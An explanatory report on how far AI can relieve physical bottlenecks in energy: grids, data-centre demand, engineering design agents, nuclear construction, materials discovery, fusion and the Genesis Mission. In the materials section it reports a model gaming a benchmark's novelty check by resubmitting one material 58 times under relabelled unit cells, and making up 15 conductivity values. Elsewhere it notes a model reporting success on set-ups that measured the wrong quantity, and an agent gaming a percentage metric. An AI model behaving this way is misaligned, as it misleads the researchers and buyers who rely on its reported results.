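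Missing equipment is harder to overcome. Smart meters make up about 43% of the world's electricity meters and only 10–15% of its gas meters. Williams and Mezossy-Dona, in *Why we can’t just wait for AI to solve the energy transition*, argue that AI without sensors and controls inside the grid can identify opportunities but never act on them. They run a grid-hardware company, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their argument is right for parts of the grid that nobody can observe or adjust remotely, but too strong for steel plants and transmission lines that already have instruments. Connecting more equipment also gives hackers more targets, and the IEA reports that cyberattacks on energy utilities tripled in four years.

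Utilities may also prefer construction because they earn a regulated profit on their own investments. At an allowed return of 10%, a $100 million line earns $10 million a year, while $1 million of sensors that do the same job earns $100,000. Better AI would not change that incentive, but a regulator could by letting the utility keep part of the money the sensors save.

### Consumption by data centres and from faster growth

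Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity for AI and other work in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Spencer and Singh project 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of global electricity demand. In *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, the energy journalist Jonathan Spencer Jones (2026) gives a projection of 465 TWh in 2030 for AI-focused data centres, triple the current amount.

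AI could also raise energy demand by making the economy grow faster. Using OECD estimates, Spencer and Singh assume that AI makes global GDP in 2035 1.3–3.8% higher than it would otherwise be. They estimate that energy demand would then be 0.9–2.6% higher, or 6–19 EJ. Energy demand rises less than GDP because much of the growth is in services such as finance and software. The IEA's summary of their work gives a range of 1–4%, which is closer to their GDP range than to their energy range. If AI brought the explosive growth that some economists consider possible, these figures would be far too low.

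### Why subtraction gives the wrong answer

The 13.5 EJ of potential savings is equivalent to 3,750 TWh, nearly eight times the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. The savings are less certain than that consumption, which has already happened, because they depend on thousands of companies installing equipment and changing how they work. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that AI will save far more energy than it uses.

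The energy saved would also come in different forms and places. Much of the saving in transport would be oil, which cannot replace electricity at a substation in Virginia. Light industry could save almost 700 TWh of electricity, but many factories are on other grids. A small saving at the place and hour of a bottleneck can do more to relieve it than a large saving elsewhere.

Most of the electricity that AI uses does not go towards producing these savings. LLMs and other large general models drive the growth in AI's electricity use, while a model that controls a cement kiln needs very little computing. A society could therefore achieve most of the savings with far fewer data centres, and building all of them would not guarantee the savings.

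Adding up the IEA's estimates does not show whether AI would raise or lower total energy use. Spencer and Singh project that data centres will use 700–1,700 TWh in 2035, about 0.7–4.3 EJ more than today. Adding 6–19 EJ for faster growth and subtracting the full 13.5 EJ of savings gives a range from a reduction of about 7 EJ to an increase of about 10 EJ. Spencer and Singh decline to calculate a net figure because the estimates differ so much in scope and certainty. Their main energy scenarios include data centres but leave out the savings and the effect of faster growth.

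### Rebound effects and payment for new supply

When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people tend to use more of it. If a technology cuts the energy needed per kilometre by a fraction e, and the demand for travel has a price elasticity of −η, total energy use becomes

E′/E = (1 − e)^(1 − η)

provided that energy is the only cost of travel. The IEA cites elasticities of −0.1 to −0.3 for petrol and diesel. With these values, a 10% efficiency gain would save about 7–9%, so most of the benefit would remain. Above an elasticity of 1 in size, energy use would rise, an outcome that economists call the Jevons paradox.

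Driverless cars could have a larger rebound because they also save the driver's time. The IEA reports that smoother driving and better routes could cut a car's fuel use by more than 20%. If the cut is 20%, a 25% increase in distance cancels it, and some of the extra kilometres could come from people who used to take the bus. AI has followed a similar pattern. The energy needed per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. People are using AI more, and tasks that involve agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

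A rebound in energy use is a loss for climate policy, but where a physical bottleneck limits supply, it can be a sign that the bottleneck has eased. If a factory saves 10 MW on a full grid and a waiting hospital or data centre uses it the next day, total consumption does not fall, but the same equipment serves one more customer.

Supporters of the AI industry reply that it also pays for new power plants through its demand for electricity. Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, says AI is becoming an "energy maker" as well as an energy user. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Planned purchases from small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later. Such contracts help developers borrow money and give manufacturers a reason to expand.

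The reactor agreements are conditional, however, and the first projects probably won't come online until around 2030. New contracts add little to total supply while turbine and transformer factories are at capacity. AI companies can add supply sooner by funding solar power and batteries, where manufacturers have more room to increase production.

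## Engineering design and simulation by language-model agents

Engineers calculate loads, draw parts, write specifications and check each other's work before anyone casts a turbine blade or pours a reactor's foundations. AI agents already do comparable work in software development, which makes engineering design the best near-term case for those who think language models can relieve physical bottlenecks. How much agents can help depends on how often engineers have to build or test a design physically, and on how much of a project's cost and delay comes from design.

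### The design loop

Engineers start from a requirement, such as the power a turbine must deliver. They draft a design, simulate it and revise it until the simulated design meets the requirement. A workshop then builds a prototype, which the engineers test. If the prototype fails, they revise the design again.

| Step | What an agent can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Turn a written brief into numerical targets | Customers and regulators decide what they want |
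| Draft | Set the dimensions in a computer-aided design (CAD) model | Engineers define which dimensions may change |
| Simulation | Start runs and read the results | Computing time and software licences |
| Revision | Find weak spots and choose the next change | Engineers review the result |
| Prototype | Write instructions for machine tools | Casting, machining and assembly |
| Test | Analyse the measurements | Test rigs and long hours under load |

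If each attempt takes d months at the computer and p months to build and test, and engineers need n attempts, development takes

T = n·(d + p)

If each round of development takes 3 months of computer work and 9 months of prototyping, and the second prototype passes, development takes 24 months. Agents that did the computer work ten times faster would cut that to 18.6 months. A design good enough to pass on the first attempt would cut it to 12 months, even if the computer work were no faster. For physical products, an agent that prevents one failed prototype can therefore save more time than one that only speeds up the computer work.

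In software, p is close to zero. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI model Claude. A programmer can rerun a program's tests after every change, and in a rewrite the old program shows what the new one should do. A manufacturer has to cast a new turbine blade before testing it, and some faults appear only in service. Reactor parts can take even longer. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the coolant pumps for China's first AP1000s, which are large Westinghouse reactors, needed extensive redesign and retesting, which added to the delays.

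### Agents that design mechanical parts

Engineers often test a part on a computer with finite element analysis, which divides the part into thousands of small pieces and calculates the forces and deformation in each. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra this kind of simulation and asked it to improve a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that expands inside a blood vessel. Like many turbine parts, a stent has a complicated shape and takes hours to simulate, though it is not energy equipment.

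The agent could change about 1,650 values in the CAD model and run 15 simulations, including one of the original design. It reduced the main measure of strain by 32% in 35 hours, and the model use cost $19. Tosca, an industrial optimiser, reduced it by 10% from the same starting point with the same number of simulations. Tosca moves a part's surface in small steps, so it could not change proportions such as the length of the struts. When Tosca started from a design the agent had already altered, the combined improvement was 20%. The team acknowledges that an expert might get better results from Tosca with different settings.

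In one control, the team swapped the strain figures between different bends in the mesh, and the agent then predicted the highest strain in the wrong places. This is good evidence that it used the simulation results and didn't just recall what it knew about stents.

An earlier design by the agent had scored 25% better than the original stent, but it was only 14% less strained in a more detailed simulation that the agent had never used. A physical test could reduce the gain further. The original was also an openly published research design, which probably left more room for improvement than a turbine blade that a manufacturer has refined for decades.

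Simulation took up most of the 35 hours. The 14 runs took about two hours each, or 28 hours in total, and mostly ran one after another because the team shared its software licences with colleagues. The agent submitted its designs in six rounds of up to three. With enough licences and processors to simulate all the designs in a round at the same time, the simulations would have taken about 12 hours, a bigger saving than a faster language model would have given.

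People still had to write the simulation set-up and the code that defined what the agent could change, and each new part needs its own version of both. In a separate trial on a simple bar, the team let six models write the set-up. Five produced a working study in most sessions, but the weakest accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing and reported success. This kind of error is worse than a bad design because every later revision improves the wrong quantity.

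*TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the power industry, the design of a rotor for the kind of compressor that feeds air into a gas turbine. A language model plans the work and directs the search, while specialised models generate blade shapes and predict their performance. Conventional flow simulations then check the best candidates. The process takes about 30 minutes on parallel computers and raised the rotor's efficiency by 1.61% over the system's first design.

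A gas turbine's compressor uses roughly half the power that the turbine section produces. An efficiency gain of that size throughout the compressor would therefore add about 1.6% to a plant's net output without installing another turbine. Manufacturers should expect less, because Du and colleagues improved their own first draft rather than a commercial compressor. An engineer with the same specialised models might also have found much of the gain, though probably more slowly.

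Agents can save the most time where each simulation is slow and conventional optimisers need many of them. Starostina and colleagues cite an agent that designed building energy systems and came within 1% of the best design after about 20 full-year simulations, while the best conventional method needed about 190. The advantage is smaller when a design has few adjustable values. A conventional statistical optimiser did about as well as many of the language-model runs on a single bend of a stent, which had only four such values.

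Drawing a part from scratch seems to be harder for models than adjusting one. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 50 design tasks, 30 of them for assemblies of several parts, based on sources such as patents, engineering standards and supplier datasheets. It argues that language models cannot write blueprints with engineering-grade tolerances, the small deviations in size that a factory may allow. A part with the wrong tolerances can pass a stress simulation and still not fit. The stent agent avoided this problem because the team's code turned its numbers into geometry. Newer models may do better on such blueprints.

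The stent and compressor studies measure what agents achieved in research projects, but not how much time a manufacturer would save. When a vendor claims that AI has cut design time by a large factor, it matters whether the vendor measured the time to a promising simulation or to a part that had passed its tests.

### Agents that do power-system calculations

Electrical engineers calculate fault currents, set protective relays and plan which generators should run. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 kinds of task like these. A program recalculates the physics of each answer and gives zero to any solution that breaks a hard limit, regardless of the explanation. In June 2026 the two best agents, one running GPT-5.5, averaged 0.97 out of 1 on the published tasks and at least 0.995 on newly generated ones.

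Four cheaper or more widely available models scored between 0.44 and 0.93. Scores depended heavily on the software around the model. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 with one agent program and 0.44 with another. Typical errors included a fault current a thousand times too small and battery schedules that exceeded the battery's capacity. Utilities that keep grid data secret may prefer to run a smaller model on their own computers, so these weaker scores could matter more to them than the best ones.

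The agents also exposed a mistake in the benchmark. All three main agents located a fault in the same section of a network, but the checking program marked them wrong. Trashchenkov found that the program contained an error and the agents were right. A utility could similarly use several agents to check each other and its own software, although all three made the same mistake on another task.

These tasks are much smaller than real grid studies. The networks have only a few connection points, and the agents never have to operate professional simulation software. Errors would also accumulate over a longer study. The agent running GPT-5.5 produced a workable answer in 81 of 82 cases. At that rate, a study with 50 steps of similar difficulty, independent errors and no checks would be free of errors only about 54% of the time. Engineers or conventional software would therefore have to check the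 steps as the agent worked.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a longer task, finding the pairs of simultaneous outages that would overload a test grid with 39 connection points. The grid's 46 lines and transformers make 1,035 possible pairs, while a grid with 10,000 lines would have about 50 million. The agents could run only a limited number of checks, and some wasted checks on pairs they had already tested. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to analyse several together. Many failures came after the agent had found the evidence it needed.

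Utilities can avoid some of these errors by leaving the calculations to conventional solvers. Chen and Anderson (2025), in *Connecting Minds*, propose 20 uses of language models for utilities, including system planning, and note that a model can call existing engineering software. In the near term, agents will probably be most useful in grid studies for preparing data for such software and explaining its results, because mistakes in the inputs are easier to find than mistakes in a language model's own arithmetic.

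### Designs that need less of a scarce part

Faster design would do little for buyers now waiting for a gas turbine, because most have ordered models designed years ago. A better design could still ease the shortage if it let factories make more turbines from the same castings, forgings and labour.

Agents could compare the transformer specifications of dozens of utilities and propose a few standard designs that would suit most of them. A factory would still have to build and test the first unit of each design.

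Designing for easier manufacture requires data about manufacturing. An agent improves whatever measure its users give it, sometimes in ways they did not intend. In the early stent trials, the model twice made the stent longer, which reduced its percentage shortening without improving the stent, so Starostina and colleagues limited the shortening in millimetres. A blade designer who wanted to ease the casting shortage would have to give the agent a measure of how many blades of each shape a foundry rejects. Foundries have those records but may not want to share them.

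A design can also improve safety while making a shortage worse. The AP1000 uses natural air flow to cool its containment, the airtight structure around the reactor, so operators have less to do in an emergency. For the air to flow, Westinghouse had to separate the containment's steel shell from the concrete around it, and the shell became five times thicker. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 70% of the rise in the containment's direct cost between 1987 and 2017 to the thicker steel. An agent might have calculated the extra steel and labour for many alternatives early on, but Westinghouse would still have had to decide how much the safety benefit was worth.

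Substitute materials could reduce the steel and labour that builders need. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that stronger steel and concrete would cut the cost of building the containment by 37%, and that automated construction would cut it by 34%. But the stronger concrete costs ten times as much as standard concrete, and the containment's direct cost was only 3–4% of the plant's in the 1970s and 1980s. If that share still holds, either change would save little more than 1% of the total, unless builders could also use it in the plant's other structures.

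### Rework in nuclear construction

Design accounts for a fairly small share of a nuclear plant's cost. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) puts engineering, procurement and construction services at 10–20% of the cost before interest, compared with 40–50% for civil works such as foundations and buildings. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cost model of a well-run American plant, which reflects a small group of the cheaper plants that entered service in 1987. Design and management make up $325 million of the modelled plant's $1.46 billion cost, or 22%. Even if design and management were free, such a plant would be at most about a fifth cheaper.

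Design errors can cost more than the design itself. Forsyth and colleagues give the example of a supplier that discovers, while making a component, that an engineer put the wrong tolerance on the drawing. The supplier's factory stands idle while the drawing goes back to the reactor company, and construction crews wait for the component. The owner ends up paying everyone for the delay and paying interest on its loans for longer.

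To estimate the total effect, Forsyth and colleagues compared the well-run plant with a second cost model that reflects typical construction experience in the same period. The typical plant costs $1.31 billion more, including interest, and takes 98 months to build instead of 72. Rework, meaning work redone because the first attempt was wrong or the design changed, caused 48% of the extra cost and 32% of the delay.

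In the model, mistakes by the plant's designers cause about 43% of the cost of rework, and starting with an incomplete design causes another 36%. Together they cost about $490 million, 50% more than the original budget for design and management. An agent that prevented most of these errors would therefore be worth more to the owner than one that did all the design and management for free.

Preventing design errors would reduce delays less than it would reduce costs. In the model, design and management caused 28% of the delay (about seven months), while equipment suppliers caused 40% (more than ten months). If agents halved the delay from design and management, the typical plant would open less than four months sooner.

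These percentages depend heavily on assumptions about how skilled each group is. Assuming somewhat less capable construction crews raises their share of the extra cost from 26% to 38%. But real projects support the main point about incomplete designs. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, both AP1000s, opened about seven years late. Their builders started before the design was complete and needed more than 180 licence amendments. Spangler and colleagues put the cost at $15,000 per kilowatt, compared with about $7,000 for a first plant built without mistakes. Westinghouse's bankruptcy and the pandemic explain only about $600 per kilowatt of the difference.

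Agents could check thousands of drawings for pipes that run through cable trays, or for dimensions that don't match a supplier's part. When an engineer changes a component, an agent could find every document the change affects. The National Academies found that the typical American utility lacks the engineers to manage a nuclear project, and cited a recommendation of 150 to 200 technical staff for a major one. Agents could help a smaller team check its contractors' work, although experienced people would still have to decide which problems justify stopping construction.

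Better checking would not prevent all rework. In the 1970s and 1980s, regulators often introduced new requirements while plants were under construction, and China's first AP1000s needed changes after the Fukushima accident. An owner in a hurry may also pour concrete before the drawings are ready. If agents could finish the detailed design months sooner, owners would have a shorter wait and less reason to take that risk.

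Some of the time lost on site has little to do with drawings. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite 1980s interviews indicating that nuclear construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were crowded or crews got in each other's way. Better scheduling could reduce some of this lost time. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, the US Department of Energy attributed the problems at Vogtle partly to an insufficiently detailed schedule, along with the incomplete design and a shortage of experienced workers.

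China's later reactors show how much time builders can save once a design is settled. Its second series of AP1000-type plants reached construction milestones about 48% sooner than the first, although most of the second-series reactors had completed only the early milestones by 2025. The first of them to finish, a larger version at Shidao Bay, took 1,961 days to connect to the grid, compared with an average of 3,205 for the first series. Chinese builders also had experienced crews and a domestic supply chain by then, so the settled design can't explain all of the improvement.

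Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the four most common American reactor designs all became more expensive as utilities built more of them. They suggest that differences in the rest of the plant, or in how builders constructed it, may have mattered more than expected. An agent that makes design changes easy could encourage more of them, when a builder would gain more from leaving the design alone. Spangler and colleagues expect the next American AP1000 plant to take seven years to build and the fourth to take five and a half, if utilities keep building them without long gaps and apply what they learned at Vogtle.

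## New materials and energy technologies, from candidate to factory

A new material can relieve a shortage more completely than a better design can, because it may remove the need for the scarce part. Finding one takes research, which has weak links of its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models how much AI could speed up research. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, is not the Charles Jones who made the estimates for the whole economy. In his model, people do some research tasks and machines do the rest. Machines include microscopes, furnaces and particle accelerators as well as AI.

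### How much AI could speed up research

The result depends on what share of tasks machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are (θ). θ is equivalent to ρ in the earlier production function, so a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

Suppose machines become λ times as productive and people keep only a fraction h of the tasks they used to do. Research on the same budget then speeds up by a factor of

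G = [(s/γ)·(1 − h(1 − γ))·λ^(−b) + h·(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here γ is the share of tasks that machines did at the start and s is their share of research spending. In Jones's main example, machines start with half the tasks and a third of the spending, and θ is −1, so b is 0.5. If AI takes over a quarter of people's tasks (h = 0.75) and machines become 100 times as productive, the first term is about 0.04 and the second is 0.5. Research then goes about 3.4 times as fast. With infinitely productive machines, it would go only 4 times as fast.

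| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up with machines 100 times as productive | Speed-up with infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 59 | 225 |

The 2.25 in the first row is higher than the 1.5 that the earlier bound gives for a third of costs at the same elasticity, because a laboratory in this model can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks.

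These figures overstate AI's effect because λ applies to every machine in the laboratory, and a language model does not make a furnace heat faster. If AI became infinitely productive at half of the machine tasks and nothing else changed, research would speed up by only 44%. Jones therefore expects large gains in mathematics and software, and possibly modest ones where experiments make up much of the work. A 44% gain would do little for anyone now waiting for an electrical transformer, but it would matter over a long period. Growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would make people about 47 times as rich after 150 years, rather than 15 times.

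The value of θ comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. The study compared research teams with different members, so it is weak evidence about how AI combines with laboratory equipment. If θ were −0.5, the limit of 4 in the table would be 8.

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides research productivity into four factors: choosing questions, forming ideas, designing candidates and testing them. Oettl argues that AI is strongest at design, which moves the bottleneck to testing. But Oettl multiplies the four factors together, so ten times as many designs would give ten times the output, however slow the tests were. A negative θ fits the argument better because slow tests would then limit the gain from more designs.

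### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Jones takes the question from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be once intelligence is abundant. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could similarly limit very capable AI:

- the speed of the outside world, including hardware and materials experiments
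- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- laws, habits and other constraints from people
- the laws of physics

Amodei nevertheless expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing faster experiments or better instruments. His evidence comes from biology, where a few researchers make a large share of the major discoveries and many discoveries could have come years earlier. Materials science has similar cases. Chemists had known about magnesium diboride since the 1950s, but nobody noticed until 2001 that it superconducts, or carries current without resistance, at up to 39 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. An AI agent with a list of known compounds and access to a laboratory might have found this decades earlier.

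Jones and Amodei disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The AI Amodei imagines directs robots and human assistants as well as analysing data, so it performs most research tasks. In Jones's model, research speeds up enormously under that condition. If people still had to do more than half of the tasks they do today, even an unlimited supply of AI geniuses could not speed up research tenfold at θ = −1.

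### From computed candidate to factory

A search for a battery material usually starts with a proposed arrangement of atoms. Researchers estimate its energy with density functional theory, an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics, and compare it with the alternatives:

ΔE = E(candidate) − E(best mix of competing compounds made of the same atoms)

If ΔE is negative, the candidate should not break down into the competing materials. A slightly positive value does not rule a material out, since diamond persists at ordinary pressure even though it is less stable than graphite. The errors in the calculation can also be as large as ΔE itself.

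Most candidates fail before anyone tries to make them. *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics* (Osama, 2026) describes a specialised model that generated 110,000 crystal structures in a search for magnetic materials for electronics. Screening left 80 candidates, and further calculations confirmed only four as stable. Newer methods try to generate fewer useless structures. In *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026), MIT researchers describe CrysVCD, a component that steers such models towards stable, practical materials.

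The times below are rough judgements for a battery material that passes each stage at the first attempt.

| Stage | Rough time | Common failure | What language models can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed candidate | Hours to weeks | A competing compound is more stable | Propose compositions, run simulations |
| Synthesis | Days to months | A different compound forms | Search the literature, suggest recipes |
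| Characterisation | Hours to weeks | Researchers misidentify the sample | Interpret measurements |
| Test device | Months to 2 years | The material reacts with its neighbours or wears out | Plan tests, analyse results |
| Pilot line | 1–3 years | Uneven coatings, too many defective cells | Look for causes in production data |
| Qualification | 1–4 years | Cells fail ageing or safety tests | Prepare test plans and documents |
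| Factory | 2–5 years | Low yield, late equipment | Help with engineering and permits |

The stages take about four to 15 years in total, and the first three take less than a year. But a group may repeat those three many times before it finds a material worth putting in a battery. AI could save years of that searching, but the wait from test device to factory would remain.

Ageing tests are one reason the later stages take so long. If a battery must survive 1,500 cycles and each cycle of charge and discharge takes six hours, the test lasts just over a year. Researchers can sometimes shorten it. In 2020 a team from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute used a specialised model to predict battery life from the first 100 cycles. The team compared 224 fast-charging schedules in 16 days, while testing them all to the end would have taken more than 500 days. Amodei expects intelligence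 to find shortcuts like this one. But the model was trained on cells of the same type, and a new chemistry may fail in a way that does not show in the early cycles. A carmaker would probably still want the full test, because a recall is expensive.

### GNoME and the A-Lab

In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME, a specialised model, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and judged about 380,000 of them stable. It was developed through active learning. The model picked promising crystals, researchers calculated their energies with density functional theory, and the model was then trained on the results. By the time of publication, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

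The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that no factory would use. The list is still a helpful starting point for a search, but its length is almost no indication of how many useful materials it contains.

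Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab tried to make such predicted compounds. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. Models trained on published recipes suggested the first recipes to try, and another algorithm revised those that failed. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the automated analysis had misread many X-ray patterns. About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements randomly occupy the same positions in the crystal. The calculations had assumed that the atoms were ordered, so a known disordered compound looked like a new ordered one. The A-Lab's team replied that its aim was to demonstrate an autonomous laboratory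 and that people could improve on the automated analysis. The robots showed that they could work around the clock, but a laboratory that misidentifies its products also bases its next experiments on wrong results.

The same problem arose with MatterGen, a specialised Microsoft model that generates crystals with requested properties. To test it, collaborators made a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The compound's measured stiffness was within 20% of the target, a fair result for the property prediction. A later critique argued that chemists had reported the disordered form of this compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

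### Language models in laboratories

Researchers began using language models in the laboratory at about the same time. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University gave GPT-4 access to documentation and robotic equipment, and the resulting system, Coscientist, planned and ran two well-known types of reaction. Agents can now carry out much longer tasks on a computer. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish. This should let more scientists use a method that previously required a specialist, although it increases the number of predictions rather than the number of tested materials.

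Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests how well language models can discover materials without help. The start-up asked seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could help cool stacked chips. A candidate had to meet targets for heat conduction, electrical behaviour and strength, and its atoms had to stay in place when slightly disturbed. The models found more than 500 previously unknown materials that passed these computed tests.

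Each model also had to write a recipe for making a thin film of its material. Experts wrote the grading criteria, and a language model calibrated against their judgements applied them. Only one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was plausible enough for a reviewer to try. Even that model's recipes were critically flawed 81% of the time, usually because they offered no reasonable way to form the right crystal. Every recipe from Kimi K3 was critically flawed. Newer models may write better recipes, but harsh grading alone cannot explain the gap between 500 materials and one plausible recipe.

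Some models also cheated. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, each time describing it with a larger repeating unit so that the novelty check would miss the match. In another, it made up 15 thermal conductivity values in a row. A factory would discover such errors only after spending money and furnace time on them.

One response is to try many more recipes. Discovered Materials puts a laboratory run at several hours and often hundreds of dollars. If each of the 500 materials needed 20 attempts, at five hours and $300 each, the search would cost $3 million and take one machine nearly six years, or ten machines about seven months. A company that needs the material can afford that, so the number of robotic laboratories could matter as much as the quality of the model's first guess.

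Periodic Labs, an American start-up, is trying this combination. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped to create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME. Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* reports that the company aims to combine language models with theory and experiment, with new superconductors as one goal. Its laboratory runs 24 hours a day, according to *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the Chinese news site 网易. Researchers and models choose a material, predict how to make it, measure what they made and use the result to choose again.

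Periodic's first model, Neon, is a language model trained further on the laboratory's data. It interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, the step that went wrong at the A-Lab. On 134 problems that the company chose because experts find them difficult, Neon succeeded 55.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored lower at a higher cost per problem, and Claude Fable 5.1 managed about 40%. Neon also led on 198 easier problems from chemical systems that its training data excluded, so it had not simply memorised answers. Software tools mattered too, with Periodic's own giving 3.8 times the success rate of a standard coding agent with ordinary diffraction software.

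A laboratory could use Neon to catch many misidentified samples, but at 55% it would still need experts for the hardest ones. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, summarises an interview in which Fedus explains why Periodic makes its own data. Published papers leave out important details of a synthesis and almost never report failures, so a model trained on them learns from a misleading sample. Fedus insists that thinking cannot replace the experiment. Yet his laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could interpret, and they asked for help. Analysis had become the bottleneck, and a language model could relieve it. Robotic laboratories may therefore make language models more valuable, and the two together could achieve more than Jones's 44% case allows.

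Other organisations are building similar laboratories. Lila Sciences, another American start-up, connects AI models to automated equipment, and Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it would open a robotic materials laboratory in Britain, linked to its Gemini models. A new material from any of these laboratories would still have to pass through the pilot line and qualification.

### Fusion

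Fusion power is a harder test because a plant needs several new technologies to work together. In a tokamak, the most common kind of experimental reactor, magnets confine a ring of hydrogen plasma hotter than 100 million degrees. The plasma moves too quickly for a person to control.

Specialised models have become good at controlling fusion plasma. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in simulation, then used it to run a real tokamak in Lausanne. It adjusted the voltages of 19 magnet coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. Two years later, a Princeton-led team used another controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. It forecast a type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and changed the heating and plasma shape to avoid it. Both results address a real obstacle, because losing control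 of the plasma can damage a reactor's walls.

AI also speeds up simulation. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, worked with national laboratories on a specialised model that finds which parts of a reactor wall lie in the shadow of other parts and so escape the most intense heat. The calculation used to take about 30 minutes and now takes milliseconds, so engineers can compare many more wall designs. Language models have played a smaller role in fusion so far, in tasks such as searching operators' logbooks and writing code.

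Commonwealth's plans depend more on magnets than on control software, and better plasma control could not have replaced the work of developing those magnets. They use tape made from a family of superconductors that physicists discovered in 1987. Manufacturers needed decades to turn the brittle material into long, flexible tape, and the company tested its first large magnet only in 2021.

Construction is another limit. In 2024 the international ITER project in France postponed the start of research on its tokamak from 2025 to 2034, partly because of the pandemic and partly because it had to repair cracked cooling pipes and sections of the vacuum vessel that did not fit together accurately enough.

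Fuel may become a bottleneck even if the reactors work. Most companies plan to use a reaction that burns tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. A reactor producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. Plants will have to breed their own tritium from lithium, which nobody has done at that scale. Their walls must also survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and no existing facility can reproduce those conditions at full intensity. This is an example of the missing data Amodei describes. An AI model can suggest a tougher steel, but someone has to build a neutron source to test it, as Spain is now doing.

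### The Genesis Mission

The largest public attempt to speed up research with AI is the American government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade by connecting AI models with supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory equipment.

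In the main example from Jones's model, AI could double the speed of research by taking over a fifth of people's tasks while machines became about five times as productive. Those machines would have to include laboratory equipment, so software alone would probably not be enough.

Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals, the largest response in the Department of Energy's history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects, or about 6% of the proposals. The October awards included 12 larger, second-phase projects worth a combined $159 million, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). The average of about $13 million per project would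 pay for a serious research programme but not for a factory.

Most of these projects are only months old, so it is too early to expect new energy technologies from them. The Department of Energy's one-year account, *FACT SHEET* (2026), emphasises inputs to research, including the scientists the department has mobilised, billions of dollars in partnerships and a foundation for later discoveries. The source of the money is also disputed. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis programme, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it. If Genesis did displace experimental work, it could worsen the bottleneck in testing.

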